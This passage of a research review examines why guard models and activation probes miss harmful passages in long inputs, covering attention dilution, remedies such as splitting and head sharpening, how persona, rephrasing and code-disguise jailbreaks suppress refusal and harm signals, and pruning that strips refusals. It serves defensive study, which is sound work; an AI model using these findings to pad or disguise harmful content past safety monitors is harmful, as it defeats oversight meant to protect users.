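| Attention to the passage and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

If attention affected recall only through the margin, the last figure should be about 0.65 × 0.83 = 0.54, close to the observed 0.56. But the researchers acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that lost attention causes the missed passages. The link between margin and recall is almost automatic, since the margin decides the verdict. The link between attention and margin could reflect lasting differences among just six guards, since a better-trained guard might have more of both at every length. Attention could also be an effect rather than a cause, since heads in later layers may attend more to a passage that early layers have already encoded as harmful.

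### Changing what the guards attend to

Interventions are better evidence of cause. In texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words, Chen and colleagues hid the filler so that the guards could attend only to the harmful passage and the template, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0%.

The researchers conclude that the gain came from preserving the evidence rather than from shortening the input. The comparison doesn't quite show this, because hiding the passage removes what the guard is supposed to find, so recall would fall whatever the effect of length. It does rule out that the guards flag any short text. The 24.0% is also surprisingly high for inputs whose visible text should be harmless. Perhaps the masking disrupted the guards, or a user's harmful request stayed visible when the researchers hid the response to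 it. Either would make the 70.2% harder to interpret.

A more specific test changed attention in only some heads. The researchers divided each head's attention per token of the harmful passage by its attention per token of the filler, ranked the heads by this ratio at every length, and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the network. Multiplying their attention to the harmful passage by 2, 4 and 8, then rescaling the weights to sum to one, raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points. The same change to an equal number of random heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

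This is the best evidence that lost attention causes guards to miss some harmful passages, but the gain is modest for such a large change. In Llama Guard 3, the leading 5% of heads gave the passage an average of 9.4% of their attention at 32,768 words. Multiplying by eight would raise that to as much as 45%. Yet the average gain across the six guards was little more than a quarter of the gain from hiding the filler. Dilution in the other 95% of heads may account for some of the difference. The filler may also change how the model represents the harmful passage before the last token attends to it.

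Experiments on misspelled questions show why correcting attention may not be enough. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typing errors in mathematics problems drew models' attention to the misspelled words and lowered accuracy. When they copied the attention pattern from the clean problem into the model's processing of the misspelled version, accuracy fell further in all four models, clearly in three. Restoring both the attention and the clean words recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models, but not in the fourth. Irrelevant text leaves the words of a harmful passage intact, so it probably alters their representation less than misspelling does.

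### What guard training changes

Chen and colleagues tested whether guard training creates new heads for finding harmful text or strengthens heads that already retrieve information. They gave the same texts to the six guards and to the base models from which the guards were developed. At the longest length, each guard ranked its heads in a similar order to its base model, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.96. But the leading 5% of heads gave the harmful passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention in the guards as in the base models. In Llama Guard 3, these heads gave the passage 9.4% of their attention, compared with 1.8% in its base model. The leading heads also supplied 34% to 51% of the total attention that the passage received in the guards, compared with 20% to 31% in the base models.

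The researchers conclude that training strengthens existing retrieval heads instead of creating new ones. This describes the full ranking of heads better than the top of it, because training also changed which heads mattered most. Of the leading heads in either the guard or its base model, only 13% for Llama Guard 3 and 9% for YuFeng-XGuard were leading heads in both.

The comparison used only harmful passages, so it can't show whether the same heads also retrieve ordinary facts. If they do, long filler would weaken both harm detection and fact retrieval through those heads.

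### Remedies as tests of dilution

If dilution hides a harmful passage, detection should recover when the passage's share of the text or of the model's attention is restored. Splitting a long text into pieces restores the passage's share of the text in the piece that contains it. When the six guards read whole texts, their average F1 for harmful content fell from 82.7% at 256 words to 40.2% at 32,768. When they read the longest texts in 256-word pieces, their average F1 was 78.1%, so splitting removed about nine-tenths of the loss. This supports the explanation but doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, because each piece is also short.

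Checking a text in pieces causes the extra false alarms described earlier. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per added piece is enough to raise the overall rate from 14.2%, for texts that fit in one piece, to the 35% seen with 64 pieces. Ordinary documents would probably trigger more false alarms, because Chen and colleagues discarded any filler that their screening models marked unsafe.

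They also tested *head sharpening*, which changes attention directly by dividing the selected heads' scores by a number below one before the softmax. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores, so the threat in the earlier example scores 6 instead of 3, while the filler stays at 0. This raises the threat's share of attention at 32,768 words from 0.9% to 15%, without anyone having to locate the threat. If a head gives the threat and the filler the same score, sharpening doesn't change the threat's share.

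The best setting, which sharpened 10% of heads by a factor of 0.5, raised F1 at the longest length from 40.2% to 56.2% and so recovered a little over a third of the loss. The table compares the two remedies as part of a full procedure, which classifies the whole text first, applies the remedy only if the verdict isn't "unsafe", and picks a setting for each text length.

| Method | F1 for harmful content (%) | False alarm rate (%) | Tokens processed, relative to one reading |
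|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 64.9 | 16.9 | 1 |
| Splitting | 82.0 | 29.4 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
| Head sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

Sharpening made the guards better at distinguishing harmful from harmless content, not just more likely to flag it. By a rough calculation from the published averages, discriminability (*d′*) rose by about 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for splitting. The results don't include a test that sharpens random heads, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on which heads were chosen.

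Some of the gain may not come from better detection of harm. Sharpening raised the average score across five benchmarks by 12.6 points, but NemotronGuard V2 and V3 gained 28 and 27 points, while the other four guards gained an average of 5. On one benchmark of long responses, the false alarm rate fell from 26.3% to 20.4%, even though the procedure never overturns an "unsafe" verdict. The rate probably fell because some unreadable outputs, which count as false alarms on safe texts, became readable.

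Splitting can also separate a quoted threat from the sentence that introduces it as a quotation. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) addresses this with a parser based on rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate to each other, for example as background or contrast. A guard scores each segment of a long response, and the method uses these relations to combine the scores. Zhang and Wan report better detection on long inputs and significantly fewer false alarms. If so, the extra false alarms from splitting come largely from the rule that flags the whole text when any piece is flagged, and detection can improve without them.

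### When the answer is not in the text

Dilution explains how a model can miss something in its input, but a model often answers from memory, without relying on a passage in the input. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in five open-weight models without chat training. For example, adding "Computers are useful." before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of the correct next word, "Berlin", by 1.1. That cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third relative to any word whose score stays the same.

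On factual questions, a short irrelevant statement lowered the right answer's score in four of the five models but raised it in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five. But a lower score doesn't always change the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that inserting "um" and "you know" hardly affected the accuracy of chat-trained models.

The model retained its knowledge of Germany when irrelevant text was added. The layers that add related facts to the representation of the country's name did so about as strongly as without the added text. Heads that pick out a stated answer also gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% for a right answer in a matching sentence.

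Kukreja and colleagues therefore searched for heads that attended to the irrelevant text while contributing less to the right answer, and called them *intrusion heads*. They studied twenty of these more closely in each model. Adding a short irrelevant prefix shifted between 9 and 25 percentage points of these heads' attention to the prefix. Much of that attention had been on the first token of the input, and in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2 XL some had been on words in the question.

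An attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so the researchers could separate the irrelevant text's contribution from the rest. The irrelevant text raised the scores of its own words but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. The right answer lost support because the question contributed less. In GPT-2 XL, the selected heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95, of which the irrelevant text directly accounted for only 0.04.

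This resembles dilution, since attention given to one part of the input is unavailable for another. A comparison with neutral filler of the same length supports this. Irrelevant statements still promoted their own words more than the filler did, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. The right answer therefore seems to lose support largely because text is added, whatever its content.

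However, the right answer's score levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, though the tests stopped at 300. The guards' recall kept falling over thousands of words. The early plateau looks more like the results on exam questions, where ten random tokens already had a measurable effect.

Stopping about ten intrusion heads from attending to the added text recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors on two arithmetic tests and two document-based tests. Doing the same to twenty heads, including some that also retrieve useful evidence, recovered only 31%. The gains were uneven. With eight irrelevant paragraphs, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 18% to 47%, but with four it stayed at 44%. Judging by the rounding, each figure comes from only 50 to 100 questions.

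The paper also reports 97.6% recovery from replacing the model's internal state at the last token with the state from a run without the distractor. This is less informative than it sounds because, in three of the four models, the researchers made the swap at layer 30 of 32. By then the undistracted run has almost finished computing its answer, so the swap largely supplies that answer.

### Words that gain support by appearing

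Niu and colleagues (2025) described *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to favour words just because they have already appeared in its input. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the rise in a word's score when text containing the word comes before the question. For example, putting "Calculator." before the question about Germany makes "Calculator" a more likely answer.

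In the Cerebras-GPT family, larger models resisted relevant falsehoods better but copied random words more. From the smallest model to the largest, the average rise in a random word's score grew from 0.82 to 1.97. The rise in a false answer's score after a false statement, such as one naming Munich as the capital, fell from 9.69 to 2.30. These models date from 2023 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current models.

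Entrainment also affects whole sentences. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a true statement about something else before a factual question, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% in its chat-trained version.

They then searched for the heads responsible for the copying. Switching off 2% to 4% of heads roughly halved the models' tendency to repeat the added sentence, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. If copying caused all the errors, about half of the lost accuracy should have returned. Less than a quarter did. Averaged over six models, accuracy was 77.5% without the added sentence and 60.7% with it, and switching off the heads raised it to only 64.5%. The chat-trained Llama model recovered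 nearly all of its small loss, which suggests that copying explains more of the errors in some models than in others.

Some of the heads involved are the same for many kinds of fact. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 kinds of relation with prompts like "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence reduced the right answer's lead over "Tokyo". Switching off 80 heads found using a mixture of relations restored 146% of the lost lead on average, which means it increased the lead by more than the added sentence had reduced it. Switching off heads that rarely turned up in searches on single relations restored only 8%.

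### One mechanism or two?

Copying words from the filler can't easily explain why guards miss harmful passages. A guard has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and copying "lighthouse" doesn't favour either answer. In question answering, a copied word can itself be the wrong answer. In the 2017 experiments, nearly all of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

The locations of the heads also suggest two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 20 leading intrusion heads were in the last third of the network, compared with 3 of the 36 heads in a published set of entrainment heads. The two sets had no heads in common, but this is weak evidence because chance would give an average overlap of only 0.7 heads.

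The two mechanisms can still work together. In *MisleadQA*, models took their answer from a near-miss passage far more often when the right passage was absent. If dilution makes the right passage hard to find, a model may likewise answer from the near miss. A guard that fails to find the harmful passage has no wrong answer to copy, so it may default to "safe".

It is less certain that guards and question-answering models lose the evidence in the same way. The filler might also push a guard towards "safe", which would be closer to adopting the distractor. Many guards raise fewer false alarms on longer texts, which is consistent with this. Chen and colleagues didn't separate the passage's contribution to the margin from the filler's, but the method Kukreja and colleagues used on intrusion heads could. If the passage's support for "unsafe" shrinks while the filler contributes nothing, dilution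 is enough to explain the misses.

Llama-3.1-8B would be a good model for a direct comparison, because three of the six guards derive from it and researchers have already mapped its intrusion and entrainment heads. Researchers could find the heads that retrieve ordinary facts from long texts, then switch off the same heads in Llama Guard 3. If the guard then missed more harmful passages than when the same number of random heads were switched off, harm detection and fact-finding would share a mechanism. Switching off the entrainment heads should reduce copied answers but leave the guard's recall about the same.

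## Are a model's internal safety features more fragile than its task features?

Suppose a guard model detects the call to burn down the Harrow Lane plant in a short text but misses it among pages about lighthouses. The harmfulness *feature* (whatever in the activations tracks harm) may have faded, meaning that the activations represent the threat less clearly in the long text. Or the activations may represent the threat as clearly as before, but the later layers or the probe that should turn them into a verdict fail to detect it, which is called a failed readout. Safety can also be fragile because retraining a model, or deleting some of its weights, removes a safeguard. Irrelevant text doesn't change the weights, so it can cause only fading or a failed readout.

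Researchers have tested safety features in each of these ways. The best evidence is for failed readouts, and better probes have fixed some of them. But the studies below did not test a task feature, such as the topic of a text, in the same way, so they don't show that safety features are more fragile.

### Harmfulness and refusal at two tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the 2025 paper that described the harmfulness and refusal directions, compared a model's activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat models add a few formatting tokens after each request. The model has read the whole request by either point. The researchers looked at both because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the formatting tokens were missing, which suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at those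 tokens.

They first located two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests that the model refused and one from harmless requests that it accepted, then checked which cluster the activations from the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had wrongly refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model accepted or refused the request. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request showed the harmfulness pattern.

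The directions computed at these two tokens are very different. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

The steering test described earlier, which asks the model whether a request could cause harm, is weaker evidence than it seems because the refusal direction probably just promotes words of refusal. Adding that direction to a harmless request left the answer at "No", which the researchers took to mean that the model still judged the request harmless. But adding it to a request about making a bomb changed that answer to "No" too, and it is hard to believe that the model had come to see bombs as harmless. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers accept that the direction may work this way. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing because that direction normally makes models refuse, yet here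 it produced "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal and the right answer for a harmful request.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) again found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The separation depends on depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. A researcher who looks only at the middle of the network could easily mistake harmfulness and refusal for one feature.

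In a third study, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another method. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They labelled the features common to all seven categories as refusal features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) and the rest as harm features.

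Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a random set of features a hundred times as large reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The harm features therefore seem to help activate the refusal features. But the labels are a little doubtful, because the researchers drew every candidate feature from a pool they had chosen for its resemblance to the refusal direction. Some of the "harm" features may be refusal features that respond to one kind of request.

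A fall in refusals can therefore come from a faded harm signal or from a failed readout, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these call for opposite remedies. A model that no longer represents the harm needs more or better safety training data, while one that still represents it needs a fix to the readout. Refusal rates don't show which has happened, and the researchers withdrew their own attempt to find out with a probe.

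### Which signal fades when the prompt changes

These studies measured how the signals change under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They didn't test irrelevant padding. Some jailbreaks resemble padding because they add text around an intact harmful request, but that text is far from neutral.

Yeo and colleagues found that adding a suffix that framed an unchanged request as fiction or satire reduced the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. They also took harmful requests reworded to look innocent and compared each successful version with a plainly harmful version of the same request. The harm features also weakened, but less than the refusal features.

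| Model | Fall in refusal features (%) | Fall in harm features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 73 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 10 |

Chua and colleagues found that the effect depends on the kind of jailbreak. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. Prompts that rephrased the request did the opposite, and prompts that disguised the request as code suppressed both. With the persona and rephrased prompts, the harm signal became strong again only after the model had begun to write its answer, which was too late to stop the answer. With the code prompts, the signal recovered only partly.

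The persona prompts are probably the best guide to how distractors act, because they mostly add text, whereas the other two change the request itself. If irrelevant pages acted the same way, they would weaken refusal more than recognition. Some evidence suggests that the refusal signal weakens as a model's own harmless reasoning gets longer. But the comparison is loose, because a persona also gives the model instructions and an irrelevant page doesn't.

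*HARC* is also a training method that ties the two directions together, so that activity along one comes with activity along the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary training on the same harmful and harmless prompts reduced it to 15.7%, but made the model refuse 23.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 3.5% for *HARC*. Tying the directions together would be unlikely to work this well if the model usually failed to represent the harm. The code prompts, which suppress both signals, still succeeded most often, at 29.0%.

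Neither study ran an equivalent test on task features. Yeo and colleagues measured arithmetic and science accuracy after suppressing the refusal features and found mostly small drops, with a larger one for Llama in science. Chua and colleagues reported an average of 0.668 on five ability benchmarks before their training and 0.670 after. These checks show that researchers can change the safety features without much damage to a model's abilities, but not whether a persona prompt also weakens the features a model uses to solve an arithmetic problem.

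### Google's probes for long prompts

Google has used probes on Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe takes little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on requests placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the long attack prompts in a similar way.

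The table compares the probes with two Gemini models that read the prompt as text and classified it.

| Detector | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring token, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
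| Design found by automated search | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |

Averaging fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose a probe scores each of 50 harmful tokens at +4 and every other token at −2, and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is +1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −1.97, so the probe misses it, although each harmful token still scores +4. An attention probe uses a weighted average, so a very long prompt dilutes its score much as it dilutes a guard model's attention. The paper says that this weighting causes too many false alarms on long prompts, but its results show the opposite problem, with no false alarms and 87.9% of attacks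 missed.

Taking the highest-scoring token avoids dilution, since extra harmless tokens can't lower a maximum. But each extra token could trigger a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold by chance, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has about a 59% chance of triggering one. This is presumably why one such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of the harmless long prompts.

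The researchers chose a compromise that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. In the example above, a window full of harmful tokens scores +4, while a window with one stray high score among nine ordinary ones scores −1.4 if the weights are equal. Without training on long prompts, this probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

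The attack signal must therefore have survived in the activations, and the averaging probes failed to detect it. Some of their misses may have come from the threshold, which the researchers set using short prompts. The linear probe flagged so few harmless long prompts that a lower threshold might have caught more of the attacks. The signal may still have weakened somewhat, but the two miss rates don't measure how much it changed because the long attacks used different requests from the short ones.

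As a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on long attacks than on short ones, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed more than half of the long ones. Long inputs evidently don't cause every language model to miss harmful requests, even at lengths far beyond those at which most of the guard models in *LongGuard* failed.

Kramár and colleagues also trained probes on the open-weight model Gemma 2 9B for other subjects, such as the topic of a news story or whether an action was just. The attention probe, which had missed most of the long attacks, was among the best on these subjects. But each probe was tested on texts much like its training texts, and none was tested on finding a short political passage in a million tokens of code. An averaging probe for politics would presumably fail at that too, because averaging over a long text dilutes the signal from a short passage on any subject. The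 long-prompt failure is good evidence against averaging, but it doesn't show that features for harm are unusually fragile.

Better readouts may not remove the whole loss. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from long conversations with AI agents. The probe updates a running summary at every token. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new conversations, at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of the harmless conversations. One language model that read the text, Kimi K3, caught 72.7%.

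Yet the probes and the text classifiers all became less accurate as more text came before a passage. The accuracy measure covers a range of thresholds, so a simple shift towards "safe" is unlikely to be the cause. The decline across such different detectors could mean that the signal itself fades. It could also mean that harmful passages late in a conversation are harder to recognise, and the researchers say they can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Only 29 conversations had passages with 128,000 or more tokens before them. The study tested no comparable probe for a harmless subject.

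### Probes that read only the last token

Some probes read only the last token of the prompt. This avoids averaging, but it depends on the model carrying the evidence of harm forward to that token. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes of this kind on three chat models, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on new harmful requests, first alone and then inside jailbreak templates, and on the harmless requests from XSTest.

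| Result | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests caught (%) | 95.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Same requests in templates caught (%) | 72.2 | 86.9 | 63.6 |
| Harmless requests flagged (%) | 23.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |

Giving the probes more capacity didn't reliably help. When Doda made them sixteen times as wide, they caught more template requests for Llama (78.0%) and Mistral (87.6%) but fewer for OLMo3 (55.7%). The probes seem to have been reading the wrong part of the activations. Doda computed the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and ordinary harmless prompts. Only 2% to 4% of its squared length lay in the part a probe could read, compared with 9% to 13% for the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts.

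Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which may explain part of this. At the last token of the prompt, activations group by whether the model will refuse rather than by whether the request is harmful. A probe at that token may learn in part to predict refusal, which jailbreaks are designed to prevent.

To see whether the evidence was present earlier, Doda located the original request inside 279 of the missed prompts and ran the same probe on the request's tokens. The probe scored at least one token as unsafe in all 279 requests, but it did the same in every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score somewhere within a request is therefore weak evidence that the probe detected the harm.

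A second method used the sequence of activations across the user's text. Doda fitted one statistical model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts, then labelled each new prompt by which model fitted it better. This caught 652 of the 696 jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed. It also reduced false alarms on XSTest to 6–15%, so it didn't catch more jailbreaks simply by flagging more prompts of every kind.

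This result suggests that the activations still held usable evidence, but every prompt with a jailbreak template also contained a harmful request, and the XSTest prompts had no templates. A method that reacted to the templates themselves would therefore score well on both. A control with harmless requests in the same templates would show how much of the recovery came from detecting harm. Doda also didn't test a task probe. A last-token probe for the topic of a request, for example, might also fail once a template surrounds the request.

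### When researchers change the weights

Claims that safety is fragile often refer to changes in a model's weights. In the best-known example, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for other tasks. They studied the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which are now old models.

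One of their methods estimates how much the model's error on a set of examples would change if a given weight were zero. For a weight *w* and an error *L*, the estimate is the average over the examples of

|*w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*|.

The researchers computed this score once on harmful requests paired with refusals and once on ordinary instructions paired with answers. They took the highest-scoring weights for safety and excluded those that also scored highly for ordinary instructions, which left about 3% of the model's weights. Removing the weights or similar components they had isolated raised the share of harmful requests the models didn't refuse from zero to more than 90%, but average accuracy on six ordinary tasks changed little.

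This shows that someone with access to the weights can easily remove refusals. It is weak evidence about the effect of distractors, which don't change any weights. A component that is small and easy to remove may still cope well with a change of input.

The 3% figure doesn't show that safety depends on fewer weights than other abilities do, either. Recognising a harmful request also requires understanding it, and the subtraction leaves out weights that serve both purposes. The same method might find a similarly small set of weights that matter for arithmetic but not for other tasks, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. They also counted a response as unsafe if it lacked the usual refusal phrases, so the result concerns refusal rather than the recognition of harm.

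Other evidence, including the fine-tuning experiments by Cao and colleagues, suggests that a model's ability to recognize harmful requests survives changes to its weights better than its tendency to refuse them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that even training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal harmfulness signal. The link between recognition and refusal is easier to break. Chua and colleagues found that further training on roughly 160 harmful examples undid the protection their method had added.

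*Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk about models with extra training in reasoning, makes a similar argument. In the speaker's example, a model complied with a harmful request because of its reasoning training. A simple change to the prompt partly restored the model's safety, so the training can't have erased the safeguard completely. The same change also made the model worse at reasoning.

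### Giving a task feature the same test

The cooking control proposed earlier for guard models would also work for probes. Researchers could train one probe to detect threats and another to detect mentions of cooking, both on short texts and at the same layer of the same model. They would then test both probes on the padded texts, matching difficulty and setting thresholds as before.

Each probe should use several readouts, such as the average over all tokens, the last token and the best ten-token window. If both probes fail with averaging but recover with windows, the failure comes from the readout regardless of subject. If the threat probe loses more *d′* than the cooking probe even with the best readout, the harmfulness feature is probably more fragile.

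The position of the filler can help distinguish fading from a failed readout. In standard chat models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so filler added after the threat can't change the activations at the threat's own tokens. If a model misses the threat only when filler follows it, the evidence is still present at those tokens and a later step has failed to use it. Fading at the threat's tokens can happen only when filler comes before them. Comparing the two positions wouldn't require a new kind of probe.

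Adding random noise to a model's activations would test how well each feature withstands general damage. The noise should have the same size and enter at the same layer while the model looks for threats, looks for mentions of cooking and solves arithmetic problems. The tasks should be equally difficult without noise, and the results should be reported as *d′* rather than refusals, since a model that produces nonsense also stops refusing. The results would still apply only loosely to distractors, because random noise pushes activations in every direction, whereas a page about lighthouses pushes them in particular directions, which may or may not overlap with those the model uses for harm.
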